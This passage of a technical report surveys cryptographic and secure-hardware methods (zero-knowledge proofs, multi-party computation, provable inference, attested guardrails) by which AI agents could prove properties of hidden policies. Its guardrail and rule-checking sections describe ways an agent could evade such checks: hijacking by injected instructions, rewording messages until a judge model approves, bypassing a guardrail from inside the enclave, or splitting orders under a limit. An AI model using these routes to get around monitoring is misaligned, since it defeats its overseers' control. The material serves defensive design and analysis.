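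If the buyer states 4, the seller has to prove that the price is at least 5, or 101 in binary, without revealing it. A three-bit number is at least 101 exactly when its first bit is 1 and at least one of the other two is 1. The seller proves the first part with Schnorr's method. For the second part, it runs the method on both remaining bits at once. The buyer sends a single challenge, which the seller may split into two that add up to it. The seller knows the right exponent only for the middle bit. For the last bit, it picks a challenge in advance and fakes the conversation, as B did in the simulation above. It then uses the rest of the buyer's challenge for the middle bit and answers that part genuinely. The buyer can't tell which conversation is fake, so it learns only that the price is 5, 6 or 7. A smartwatch can handle the calculations.

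In another of the examples, the seller has to prove a property of its prices before any trade. It charges s₁ for a 50 per cent chance of getting the item and a further s₂ for the other 50 per cent. A buyer gets nothing if half its stated value is below s₁, and gets the item for certain if half its stated value is at least both prices. Suppose s₁ is 30 and s₂ is 20. A buyer that values the item at 55 gets nothing if it is honest, but if it claims a value of 60, it gets the item for 50 and gains 5. Honesty is always a buyer's best strategy only if s₁ is no greater than s₂. The seller can prove this inequality with the same bit-by-bit method, without revealing either price. A seller can prove that it computed any function correctly by also committing to every intermediate bit of the calculation.

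### From one seller to two agents

Much of this also applies to an agent's conditional commitment. The policy corresponds to the mechanism, the verdict on the counterpart to the players' reports, and the agent's action to the outcome. An earlier version of the paper even described players who commit to hidden strategies in a multi-move game and prove only certain properties of those strategies.

In commit-and-run, however, only the designer makes a commitment; the players report their information and don't have to prove anything. Two agents that condition on each other must both commit. As in the one-bit verdict game, their promises aren't circular if each concerns only the agent's own rule. Each agent proves that its bits are 1 and 0, and treats a valid proof from the other as a pass. It doesn't matter much who goes first, because if A publishes its proof and B never replies, A's policy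 is to treat the silence as a fail and defect.

B could copy A's commitment and proof and present them as its own. They would pass the check, although B would have committed itself to nothing. To prevent this, each agent can include its name in the hash that produces the challenge, so that the proof fails under any other name.

This approach works when both sides can write down the required property in advance. It doesn't work for an agent like the proof-searching program, which reasons about its particular counterpart's text, because that text is now hidden. Canetti and colleagues leave out a related case, in which someone has to choose between hidden mechanisms from competing designers. Knowing that each mechanism has its stated properties doesn't show which is better.

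Their task was also easier because they concentrated on two properties that economists had already defined precisely: that participants don't lose by taking part, and that they do best by reporting honestly. They acknowledge that a proof can't show whether a mechanism respects the spirit of a law, because someone would have to look at the mechanism itself. The same goes for a promise to negotiate in good faith. The agent's principal also needs a formal proof that the policy has the property before it can produce a zero-knowledge version, and for large neural networks both steps take a lot of computation.

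The protocol detects cheating but does not prevent it. A seller who announces a false outcome can't produce a valid proof, so the buyer can complain or walk away. But in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, A may already have defected and collected its payoff of 5 by the time B notices that A's proof is missing. The agents need something that blocks any action that lacks a valid proof, such as a payment system that releases money only after checking the proof.

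### What the outcome gives away

The hiding requirement allows players to learn whatever they could infer if a trustworthy mediator ran the mechanism. In the pricing example, a buyer that makes a purchase learns the exact price and may be able to work out the seller's costs from it. Canetti and colleagues report that in one family of auction-like mechanisms, a single outcome and the reports that produced it are enough to recover all the designer's hidden settings.

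Other outcomes reveal much less. Suppose a company secretly commits to pay a contractor a fixed share of its revenue after costs. Revenue is 100 and the contractor receives 12. That could be 20 per cent of 60 or 15 per cent of 80, and the contractor can't tell which, so both the share and the company's costs stay private.

A seller can also hide its price by using a lottery. If the price is 6 and the maximum is 8, the buyer pays 8 with probability 6/8 and nothing otherwise, so it pays 6 on average. Both sides contribute random numbers to the draw, so neither can rig it, and the buyer sees only whether it paid 8 or 0. This protects a single sale much better than a series. If the buyer made 100 purchases and paid in 75 of them, it could estimate the price quite well. An agent's policy has the same weakness, because each action the agent takes in a new situation reveals a little more of the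 policy to its counterpart.

### Evaluating two policies together

Commit-and-run also requires the players to reveal their information. If both sides have secrets, they can use secure multi-party computation, a family of methods for computing a function of several private inputs so that each party learns only the result.

Suppose A and B want to know whether both would accept a price of 110. Let a be 1 if A would accept and 0 if not, and define b the same way for B. They want to compute a × b.

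1. A picks a random bit s and prepares two messages, s and s + a, counting 1 + 1 as 0. If a = 1 and s = 1, the messages are 1 and 0.
2. B takes the first message if b = 0 and the second if b = 1. The two sides use oblivious transfer, a cryptographic exchange that keeps A from learning which message B took and B from reading the other one. With b = 1, B gets 0.
3. Both reveal what they hold. A has s = 1 and B has 0. The sum is 1, so there is a deal.

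If b had been 0, B would have received s, and the sum would have been 0 whatever A's answer was. When there is no deal, an agent that accepted can infer that the other refused, but one that refused learns nothing about the other's answer.

The agents don't have to reveal their bits at step 3. Each bit looks random on its own, so the agents can use them as inputs to another calculation. Any program with a limited running time breaks down into additions and multiplications of bits, so two agents can evaluate whole policies this way, without a host to run the arena. The joint computation could compare the two programs' texts, run each policy against the other or search for proofs about both, and output only a pass or a fail. This also handles agents that condition on each other's exact policies, because the computation has both policies as inputs from the start.

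A dishonest agent could enter a policy that it doesn't intend to use. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed in 1987 how to deal with much of this problem. The parties first commit to their inputs, then prove in zero knowledge, with every message, that they are following the rules. It is harder to stop one side from quitting after it gets the result but before the other side does. For some tasks, including tossing a fair coin, no two-party protocol can prevent this entirely. An agent can limit the damage by treating a missing verdict as a fail.

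Canetti and colleagues also point out a strategic drawback. Hiding the players' information gives them more moves during the protocol, and so more opportunities to threaten one another. The method does work in practice, though, and they cite a Danish auction of allowances for growing sugar beets as an example.

### Could AI break the proofs?

All these guarantees depend on certain computing problems being hard. The table shows the assumptions behind the methods described here and some widely used proof systems.

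| Method | Hard problem |
|---|---|
| The toy proof and the secret-price example | Discrete logarithms |
| The general theorem on hidden mechanisms | Any one of four options: the RSA problem; learning with errors; a relative of discrete logarithms plus learning parity with noise; a version of that relative for elliptic curves with pairings |
| Groth16, which produces very short proofs | Relatives of discrete logarithms on elliptic curves with pairings |
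| Bulletproofs | Discrete logarithms, usually on elliptic curves |
| STARKs | Finding two inputs with the same hash |

The RSA problem is closely related to factoring large numbers. Discrete logarithm problems can also use elliptic curves, which allow shorter keys, and some of these curves support an extra operation called a pairing. Learning with errors is the problem of recovering secret numbers from equations with small random errors. It is closely tied to problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Learning parity with noise is a similar problem with bits. A large quantum computer could solve the RSA and discrete logarithm problems, but there is no known efficient quantum attack on the general form of the other problems in the table.

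Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. Cryptographers trust them because experts have failed for years to solve them, and AI has weakened that argument. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had survived two rounds of expert review over two years as a candidate for a US standard. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for around $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert on lattices. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key for HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew their scheme. The attack uses a symmetry specific to HAWK and doesn't affect any method in the table.

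Factoring records still fall well short of the RSA keys in common use, which have at least 2,048 bits. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the factors of an 896-bit challenge number, which he found with Claude in September. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, this took ten days and about 30 years of processing time on graphics chips, using existing factoring software that Claude helped to adapt. *New RSA number factored* estimates that breaking an 862-bit RSA key is about as hard as guessing a 74-bit key, and each extra bit of a guessed key doubles the work. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, judged 2,048-bit RSA keys to be still out of reach of ordinary computers.

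In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed a much more serious problem. Their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected schemes, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. If so, Groth16, most uses of Bulletproofs and at least two of the theorem's four options are in doubt. Principals should not base new long-lived commitments on any of these.

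The weaknesses don't affect the new US standards for cryptography that can resist quantum computers, some of which rely on lattices. However, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, examines a new quantum attack on lattices with a repeating algebraic structure, which designers use because they are more efficient. The attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations to break the smallest versions of the current standards, so it is useless in practice, but the group expects improvements. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its results strengthened the case for them. Learning with errors on unstructured lattices is therefore probably the safest of the theorem's four options, though it is slower.

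STARKs avoid all of these problems by relying on hash functions. Anthropic reported that Claude had also improved attacks on Poseidon, a hash function designed for zero-knowledge proofs, but by less than a factor of ten. If someone broke Poseidon, designers could switch to another hash function, though most others would make the proofs slower.

The type of commitment determines what an agent loses when an assumption fails. If discrete logarithms became easy, A could open its toy commitment as either bit, so B could no longer rely on new proofs. But A's old secrets would be safe, because 4 would still fit both bits equally well. The general protocol for hidden mechanisms protects secrecy only against attackers with limited computing power, so a competitor could save its messages today and might be able to recover the policy years later. No commitment can unconditionally both hide a policy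 and prevent the agent from switching it, because if the commitment fits two policies equally well, someone with enough computing power can open it as either.

CIRG recommends combining schemes that rely on different mathematical problems. A principal could commit to its policy twice, with a separate proof for each commitment, and its counterpart could insist on checking both. A cheat would have to break both systems to pass with a bad policy. But an attacker who wanted to read the policy would need to break only one, unless both commitments hide it unconditionally.

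## How far do such proofs reach for agents built on large neural networks?

The policies in the toy examples were two bits long. A language model has billions of weights, and how much a principal can prove about one depends on the statement. Suppose a seller's agent has promised to quote a delivery time of at most five days to any buyer that pays in advance. The seller has published a cryptographic commitment to the agent's network, and the agent has just quoted four days. The seller could try to prove any of these statements:

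| Statement | What the buyer learns |
|---|---|
| The committed network produced this quote | Nobody swapped in another network or edited the quote |
| This quote keeps the promise | Four days is within the limit |
| The committed network keeps the promise on every input | Every quote from this network will be within the limit |

Only the statement about every input certifies a policy in advance. A proof that the committed network produced the quote would still be valid if the seller had trained that network to break its promises next week, and a proof about one quote doesn't cover later ones. But the statement about every input is also by far the hardest to prove.

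### Proving where an output came from

Language models normally calculate with floating-point numbers, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and the number of requests processed at once. A proof needs arithmetic that always gives the same result. The prover therefore converts the network's values to whole numbers, looks up functions such as exponentials in fixed tables, and proves that every multiplication, addition and lookup is correct.

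Until recently, proving a large model's computation was very slow. Xia, Xu and Wang's *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. It also lists Attestable, a newer commercial system that is about 20 times faster on a larger model. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, and Solberg's *Sable* (2026) described another system and compared the two.

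| System | Parameters in the model | Tokens proved per second | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2.6 | Under 0.2 MB |
| Attestable | 31 billion | 53 | 4.6 to 8.3 MB |
| Sable | 32 billion | 44 | 141 MB |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 111 | 19 MB |

Each system ran on a single graphics processor, but the processors differed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 2.4 seconds to check a zkLLM proof for a 7-billion-parameter model, and checking a Sable proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core. With Sable, proving is still 41 to 50 times slower than running the model, and with FlashProve it is 70 to 95 times slower, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. But Solberg puts the price of proving a 4,096-token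 request at 6.4 cents, which is too little to matter in any deal worth negotiating.

Some systems prove more than a single pass through the network. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) covers every token of an answer, and *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) covers an agent's whole transcript, including its calls to outside tools. Both prove about three tokens per second on ordinary processors with GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Storing the weights less precisely barely speeds up proving. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) took 526 seconds to prove 16 tokens of a larger GPT-2 model with 16-bit weights, and 525 seconds with 8-bit weights.

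Such a proof applies to the whole-number version of the network, which differs somewhat from the seller's original model. Solberg found that Sable's version of one model gave the same most likely next token as the original only 86.3 per cent of the time. The seller therefore has to use the converted network in the negotiation, and the buyer can't assume that tests of the original apply to it.

An agent that chooses its words partly at random could also generate 20 replies and send the one that suits it best. Sable prevents this by deriving the random numbers from a value the client supplies. FlashProve doesn't check random choices. By default, each of its proofs covers only one token, and when it checks a whole reply, it accepts a truncated one. A seller could trim "You can cancel within 30 days for a fee of 20 per cent" to "You can cancel within 30 days" and the proof would still pass.

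FlashProve hides the weights, but each Sable proof leaks a little information about the network, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a private model's weights. Both systems rely on hash functions, so the weaknesses in RSA and elliptic curves that AI companies disclosed in December don't affect them.

### When a few outputs are the whole policy

Like test runs, proofs about single outputs can cover a whole policy if there are few possible inputs. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, two proofs are enough to show that the committed network answers "cooperate" to a pass and "defect" to a fail. If each answer is a single token, FlashProve could probably certify this commitment for a 400-billion-parameter model in a few minutes. Proofs for the 1,023 histories of a ten-round game, with up to 1,024 tokens of input each, would take about 2.6 hours and fill 19 gigabytes at the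 speed and proof size in the table.

The agent's standing instructions are also part of its input, and they may contain the pricing rule. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that can hide the input as well as the weights, but the principal would then also have to prove that the two hidden inputs differ only in the verdict. Like testing, this approach fails once the counterpart can send messages in ordinary language.

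Some methods need less computation because they prove only part of each calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a sample of the network's layers, and reached a 70-billion-parameter model in a single run. If a verifier checks a random half of the layers, a change to one layer goes undetected half the time. With the original payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 and no false fails, that is the highest false-pass rate at which honesty does at least as well as cheating. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* tests a method that needs even less computation. A client can verify its proofs in 12 milliseconds, but they reveal some of the weights to the client.

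### Proving a property of a whole network

For small networks, a principal can prove a statement about a continuous range of inputs. In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) built PANDA, a system that proves a hidden network's outputs stay within stated limits for every input close to a chosen one. They used it mainly to prove robustness, meaning that slight changes to an image or a text do not change how the network classifies it. PANDA handled 2.9 million parameters, whereas FairProof, an earlier system that proves characteristics such as race or gender do not affect the result for a given person, can handle only about 100.

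PANDA builds on software that calculates limits on each layer's possible outputs. Finding good limits takes a long search, so the prover does the search privately and proves only that the limits it found are valid. A common type of neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the input can be anything from −2 to 4. The straight line from (−2, 0) to (4, 4) is never below the neuron's output in that range. Because the output curve only bends upwards, the prover can establish this for every input in the range by checking the two ends. Neurons with S-shaped curves need four checks.

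For the largest network with the simpler neurons, generating a proof took 226 seconds on one processor core, and verifying it took 9.6 seconds. With neurons that use an S-shaped activation function, these times rose to about 330 and 14 seconds.

A statement of this form can express a simple commitment. Suppose a small network takes a price, a quantity and a payment date and returns a delivery time. The seller could in principle prove that the delivery time is at most five days for every order in a given range, without revealing how the network sets its prices.

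Language models are well out of reach of such proofs. PANDA's running time grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width, so a plain network with 32 layers of 8,192 neurons, or about 2 billion parameters, would take the same core roughly 86 days. The proof would cover one small range of inputs, and the calculated limits would probably be too loose at that size to prove anything useful.

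PANDA can also fail to prove a promise that the network keeps, and its proof reveals the number and size of the layers. As with proofs of outputs, the proof applies to a whole-number version of the network, and Zhong and colleagues checked only by experiment that this version gives the same results. They timed versions of the protocols that don't hide anything, although they expect hiding to add only a small constant factor.

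Proofs of accuracy reach larger models because they cover a set of test questions rather than a range of inputs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is a method for proving how well a committed language model performs on inputs that an auditor chooses. Xia and colleagues list 131 seconds for the main operations of a 512-token audit of a 13-billion-parameter model, and under half a second to verify them. The 131 seconds is the sum of separate benchmarks on artificial data. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine schemes that certify accuracy or fairness on a fixed set of audit data, and found that the certificates need not hold on new data.

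### Proving that an action followed a rule

Proofs about a single action can take thousands of times less computation, because they concern a number and not how the agent arrived at it. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes a trading agent that has to convince a risk-control agent that a client's order is within a limit of $10 million. The trading agent keeps the order's size, $7.35 million, private. It proves in 6.2 milliseconds that the order is within the limit, and the risk-control agent checks the 608-byte proof in 1 millisecond.

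The proof uses commitments like those in the toy example, but to whole numbers instead of bits. Dividing one commitment by another gives a commitment to the difference. A new example again uses g = 2 and h = 3, with arithmetic modulo 23, a limit of 5 and an order of 3.

1. The agent commits to the order with r = 4. The commitment is 2³ × 3⁴ = 648, which leaves 4.
2. The verifier divides 2⁵, which leaves 9, by this commitment. The result is 8, since 4 × 8 = 32 also leaves 9. It is a commitment to 5 − 3 = 2, although the verifier knows neither the order nor the difference.
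3. The agent proves, bit by bit, that both hidden numbers are between 0 and 7.

An order of 6 would make the difference −1. Exponents work modulo 11 here, so this counts as 10, and the agent could not complete the proof.

A small program called a gateway checks the proofs. It contains no language model, so nobody can use prompts to make it accept an invalid proof. It issues a fresh random number for each request so that an agent cannot reuse an old proof. It also accepts only rules the organisation has signed, which stops a compromised agent from registering a looser limit.

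However, the proof shows only that the committed number is within the limit, not that it is the true size of the order. An agent with a $12.5 million order could commit to $7.35 million and still produce a valid proof. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap. It affects any proof about a principal's private information, including a seller's costs or the strength of Country 2's army.

One remedy is to create the proof where the data is stored and have the database sign the commitment. This works well between departments of one company but is much weaker between companies, because the seller owns the database that holds its costs. Gopalakrishna also designed a version in which secure hardware attests to the program that read the number, but tested it only with a stand-in for the hardware. Even with real hardware, someone could feed the program false data unless it had a protected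 connection to the original records.

Some published proof times were not measured. Adapala and Alugubelly (2025) proposed in *The Aegis Protocol* that agents prove their compliance with policies, and reported a median of 2.79 seconds per proof. They simulated the agents and drew the proof times from a distribution they had set to have roughly that median.

A proof of permission also has to specify what it permits. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) defines authorization as a relation between an agent, an exact request, the circumstances and a particular version of a policy. If the proof omits the agent, another agent can use it. If it omits the request, an agent could get approval to buy paper and then use the proof to buy a car. The paper's prototype doesn't yet include the circumstances. The paper also points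 out that evidence of permission doesn't show what the agent then did.

Gabbay's certificates of validity apply to a wider range of rules. His method turns a logical statement into a polynomial that equals 0 if the statement is true and is positive if it is false. "x equals y" becomes (x − y)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Let v be 1 if the counterpart passes and 0 if it fails, and let a be 1 if the agent cooperates and 0 if it defects. The rule "cooperate after a pass and defect after a fail" is then

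((v − 1)² + (a − 1)²) × (v² + a²) = 0.

If the agent defects after a pass, the left side is 1 × 1 = 1, so the certificate fails. If it cooperates instead, the first factor is 0, so the left side is 0 and the rule holds. A zero-knowledge proof can then show that the polynomial is 0. Gabbay's paper provides the mathematics and leaves a full implementation to later work.

A proof can also control a payment. In *zk-agreements* (Liu and Green, 2025), a buyer and a seller sign a private contract, publish a commitment to it and lock the money in a program on a blockchain. An evaluator later collects data on what happened, and sealed hardware uses the contract's terms to calculate the seller's share. If that share is 80 per cent of a $1,000 deposit, the program checks a zero-knowledge proof, then pays $800 to the seller and $200 to the buyer. The proof links the payment to the registered contract,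 but the parties must still trust the hardware's calculation and the evaluator's data. On the Ethereum blockchain, registering and settling one agreement costs about 74 times as much as a simple transfer.

Gopalakrishna's system, Liu and Green's system, and PANDA all use elliptic curves. They would need different cryptography if the weaknesses disclosed in December are as broad as reported.

### Proving the checker and leaving the model alone

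Most of these systems put a small rule-checking layer between the network and the outside world, much like the filter that Melo and colleagues describe, and prove nothing about the network itself. The layer blocks any action that arrives without a valid proof, so the rule holds even if the network is dishonest or malicious instructions in a document have hijacked it. The agent as a whole, network and layer together, therefore has a guarantee that covers every input, which nobody can prove for a large network alone.

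Gopalakrishna notes that the layer, like the filter, has to control every way the agent can take the action. If the seller's agent can also place orders by email, it can get around the limit on its orders.

Blocking is also not enough to enforce a promise to do something. The layer can stop an agent from cooperating after a fail, but after a pass it can stop the agent from defecting only if defection is an action it can block, such as a withdrawal. If defecting means doing nothing, as when a seller keeps the money and never ships, the layer has to take the promised action itself.

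A rule that checks each action separately can miss the combined effect of several. Under a limit of $10 million per order, an agent can split a $12 million order into two $6 million orders that each pass. The layer could keep a running total, but the principals would have to think of this when they write the rule. The rule also wouldn't stop the agent from misleading a buyer about the quality of the goods, or from using a pattern of permitted prices to signal to a competitor.

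Rules that require judgement are the hardest to enforce this way. Gopalakrishna's example is whether a message is appropriate for a client, which nobody can reduce to arithmetic. A system called NiyamAI addresses this by having a separate model judge each action and letting the action through only with a proof that the judge ran correctly. Such proofs are now fast enough for a large model to be the judge, at least for decisions that can wait a few minutes. They prove that the committed judge approved the action, but not that it was right to approve it. A dishonest agent can also keep rewording a message until the judge lets it through.

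## Can secure hardware act as the inspector?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can inspect a policy at close to a processor's normal speed because it runs an ordinary checking program and signs the result instead of proving it mathematically. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites measurements in which NVIDIA graphics processors lost at most 7 per cent of their speed in this mode, whereas the fastest cryptographic proofs for large models take at least 40 times as long as the computation itself. But both sides have to trust the company that made the chip.

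### How the hardware signs a verdict

A trusted execution environment (TEE) encrypts the memory of the program inside it and blocks all other software on the machine from reading or changing it, including the hypervisor, which a cloud company uses to run many customers' virtual machines on one server. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares six kinds of TEE that AI agents could use. Intel's SGX protects part of an application, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, and NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to the graphics processor, where large models run.

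Suppose a buyer wants to know whether the seller's agent cooperates after a pass and defects after a fail, and the seller wants to keep the rest of the policy private. They agree on a short checking program that both can read. The steps below combine the procedures in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan et al., 2026) and *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025).

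1. The machine loads the checking program into the TEE, and the hardware records a hash of the program, called the measurement.
2. The program creates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but only the program can decrypt it. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement and the public key.
3. The seller checks the statement, encrypts its policy with the public key and sends it in.
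4. The program runs the policy on both inputs and works out the verdict.
5. The program hashes the question and the verdict together. The hardware signs this hash and the measurement with a secret key that should never leave the chip.
6. The program deletes the policy and stops.

The document signed in step 5 is the remote attestation. The buyer first checks its signature against the chip maker's published key, which confirms that the document came from a genuine TEE. The buyer then computes the measurement from the checking program's public code and compares it with the signed one. The two would differ if the seller had changed a single line of the code. Finally, the buyer hashes the question and the verdict it received, and compares the result with the signed hash. These wouldn't match if the seller had changed a fail to a pass.

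In a negotiation, the question should include a fresh random number from the buyer, or the seller could reuse an old attestation. The signed hash should also cover a cryptographic commitment to the policy, because otherwise it shows only that some policy passed. A plain hash doesn't always hide the policy. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, there are only four possible policies, so the buyer could hash all four and see which one matches.

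The seller needs to read the checking program before step 3, because the hardware would run and sign any program, including one that published the policy.

Besides running tests, the checking program could search for proofs, or take in both agents' policies and host the arena that Nesov proposed. But the attestation shows only that the agreed check ran, so a weak check gives the buyer weak evidence even if the signature is genuine.

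### Proving that a guardrail ran

A developer can advertise a guardrail, a program that screens what an AI agent reads, writes or does, and then leave it switched off. Users can't tell, because the agent is private. Jin and colleagues put a public guardrail inside a public wrapper program that handles all the agent's inputs and outputs. The hardware measures the wrapper, and the developer then loads the private agent as secret input. A user can ask for an attestation that the guardrail ran on a particular reply. Other systems combine the same kind of rule-checking layer with zero-knowledge proofs, but this one uses a hardware signature instead.

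They built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and answers messages for its owner, and ran it in Nitro Enclaves, the TEEs offered by Amazon Web Services. They tried two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, a model that flags unsafe content, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web.

| Task | Without a TEE | With a TEE | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
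| Agent's reply in the content-safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki check | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Agent's reply in the factual test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Producing an attestation took about another 100 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary machine that could run the agent, mainly because a Nitro Enclave has to hold all its software in memory. Even a small contract could absorb that cost.

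Jin and colleagues also simulated tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the agent's reply in 100. Verification detected every change. These trials tested the software, not the hardware. Users still have to trust AWS, which runs the machines and vouches for the attestations.

They also warn that proving a guardrail ran does not prove safety. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of safe content. An inspector with these error rates would narrowly fail to support cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, because it would pass 46 per cent of what it should fail, and the limit is 44.5 per cent when the false-fail rate is 11 per cent. These rates also don't account for a dishonest developer trying different wordings on the public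 guardrail until one gets through. A financial news agent, for example, could give misleading advice and attach a valid proof.

The wrapper also has gaps. The hardware doesn't measure the agent, so an agent that can run commands inside the TEE might bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only text instructions, which the machine can't execute. In their experiments, the agent's language model, GPT-5.1, ran on an outside service that users had to trust separately. Forough and colleagues point out that an agent's memory, tools and connections to other agents can lie outside the sealed area, and they found no established framework that protects the whole system.

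### Private tests for a private model

In Proof-of-Guardrail, only the developer has a secret. Schnabl and colleagues consider audits in which the auditor has one too, because a company that knew the test questions could train its model to pass. Their protocol has three stages:

1. The company can compress its model inside a TEE, which attests that the smaller version came from the original. This stage is optional.
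2. The company and the auditor send their encrypted model and tests to another TEE. It runs the tests, then publishes a single overall result with hashes of the model and the tests.
3. When someone uses the model, a TEE checks that its hash matches the published one and refuses to run any other model. Each answer carries an attestation that links it to the audit result.

This is closer to certifying a conditional commitment, because the result describes the model before it acts, whereas a guardrail checks one output at a time. But it is still black-box testing. Keeping the tests secret makes them harder to cheat on, but it also prevents a counterpart from judging them, so the counterpart has to rely on whoever approved them, which in this protocol is a regulator.

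Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their TEE had no graphics processor, produced 1.84 tokens per second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An uncompressed model on a graphics processor without a TEE produced 202 tokens per second and cost 12 cents per 100,000, so the TEE cost about 48 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the missing graphics processor. With the same number of processor cores, the TEE only roughly doubled the cost. They expect that a graphics processor with its own TEE could bring the total down to about five times the ordinary cost.

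Compression also lowered the model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 58.9 to 51.4 per cent. If a company has the compressed model audited and then deploys the original, its users have to assume that the audit result still applies.

### Showing an invention before selling it

Deletion, the last step of the inspection, could also help with what economists call a hold-up problem. An investor won't pay for an inventor's idea before seeing it, but no longer needs to pay afterward. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes having AI agents negotiate inside a TEE, which would work like an unbreakable non-disclosure agreement.

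In their model, an invention is worth ω with the buyer's investment and α₀ω if the seller develops it alone, where α₀ is between 0 and 1. Only the seller knows ω. If the seller discloses a part of the invention worth ω̂, the payoffs are:

| | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer pays a price P | P + α₀(ω − ω̂) | ω̂ − P |
| The buyer uses the idea without paying | α₀(ω − ω̂) | ω̂ |

The buyer is better off by P if it doesn't pay, however much the seller has disclosed. A seller who expects this discloses nothing, so the buyer doesn't invest. The seller ends up with α₀ω and the buyer with nothing.

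The TEE changes the order of events:

1. The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget, and the seller gives its agent the invention.
2. Inside the TEE, the seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and they bargain over the price.
3. If both accept, the TEE releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either refuses or time runs out, it deletes everything.

Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents divide the gain from trade equally. The gain is ω − α₀ω, so the seller receives

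α₀ω + (ω − α₀ω)/2 = θω, where θ = (1 + α₀)/2.

For an invention worth $10 million with investment and $4 million without it, α₀ is 0.4 and θ is 0.7. The buyer pays $7 million and keeps $3 million of the value. Without the TEE, the seller would have had $4 million and the buyer nothing. The main theorem is that, with secure hardware and perfect agents, full disclosure at this price is the only equilibrium outcome. This holds only once both sides have agreed to use the TEE. If one refuses, the other gains nothing by opting in, so mutual refusal is also an equilibrium.

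Full disclosure inside a TEE also has an advantage over zero-knowledge proofs, which establish only the properties the buyer thinks to ask about. In an example from Stephenson and colleagues, a buyer who wants a forklift receives proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds, but the product is an elephant. This advantage matters less for a conditional commitment, because the parties already know which property they want to check.

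The model also allows for agents that make mistakes. Suppose the buyer's agent aims to pay θω but makes a random error, which is as likely to be negative as positive. The seller's agent rejects any offer below θω, even one that beats developing the invention alone, so half the deals fail. When the error is positive, the budget limits the overpayment. If inventions are worth anything from 0 to 1 and θ is 0.6, the buyer still profits on average with errors of up to 0.6 in either direction. Without a budget, the limit is 0.4. Those are large errors, since the average invention is worth 0.5.

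To allow for insecure hardware, Stephenson and colleagues divide the secret among TEEs run by different companies, so that reconstructing it takes any k of them. Suppose k companies conspire to steal the secret and share its value. Let p_k be the probability that they get caught and C the penalty each would then pay. The theft doesn't pay if

(1 − p_k) × ω/k ≤ p_k × C, or equivalently ω ≤ k × p_k × C / (1 − p_k).

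The right-hand side is the maximum value of a secret the arrangement can protect. A seller with a more valuable invention discloses only part of it. In their example, three out of five companies would have to conspire, the probability of detection is about 4.4 per cent and each conspirator would face a $7.5 billion penalty, so the limit is about $1 billion.

That estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a company caught stealing would lose all its future profit from TEEs. A technician with access to one server has much less to lose. For a single TEE, with a penalty of $1 million and the same assumed 0.5 per cent chance of detection per TEE, the formula gives a limit of about $5,000.

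### Promising to forget

A program in a TEE can delete what it has learned and prove that it ran the code to do so, whereas people can't choose to forget. Schlegel and Sun study how this ability changes games. They imagine a pill that makes a player forget chosen facts. The player can take it only once, and the other players can see that it has done so.

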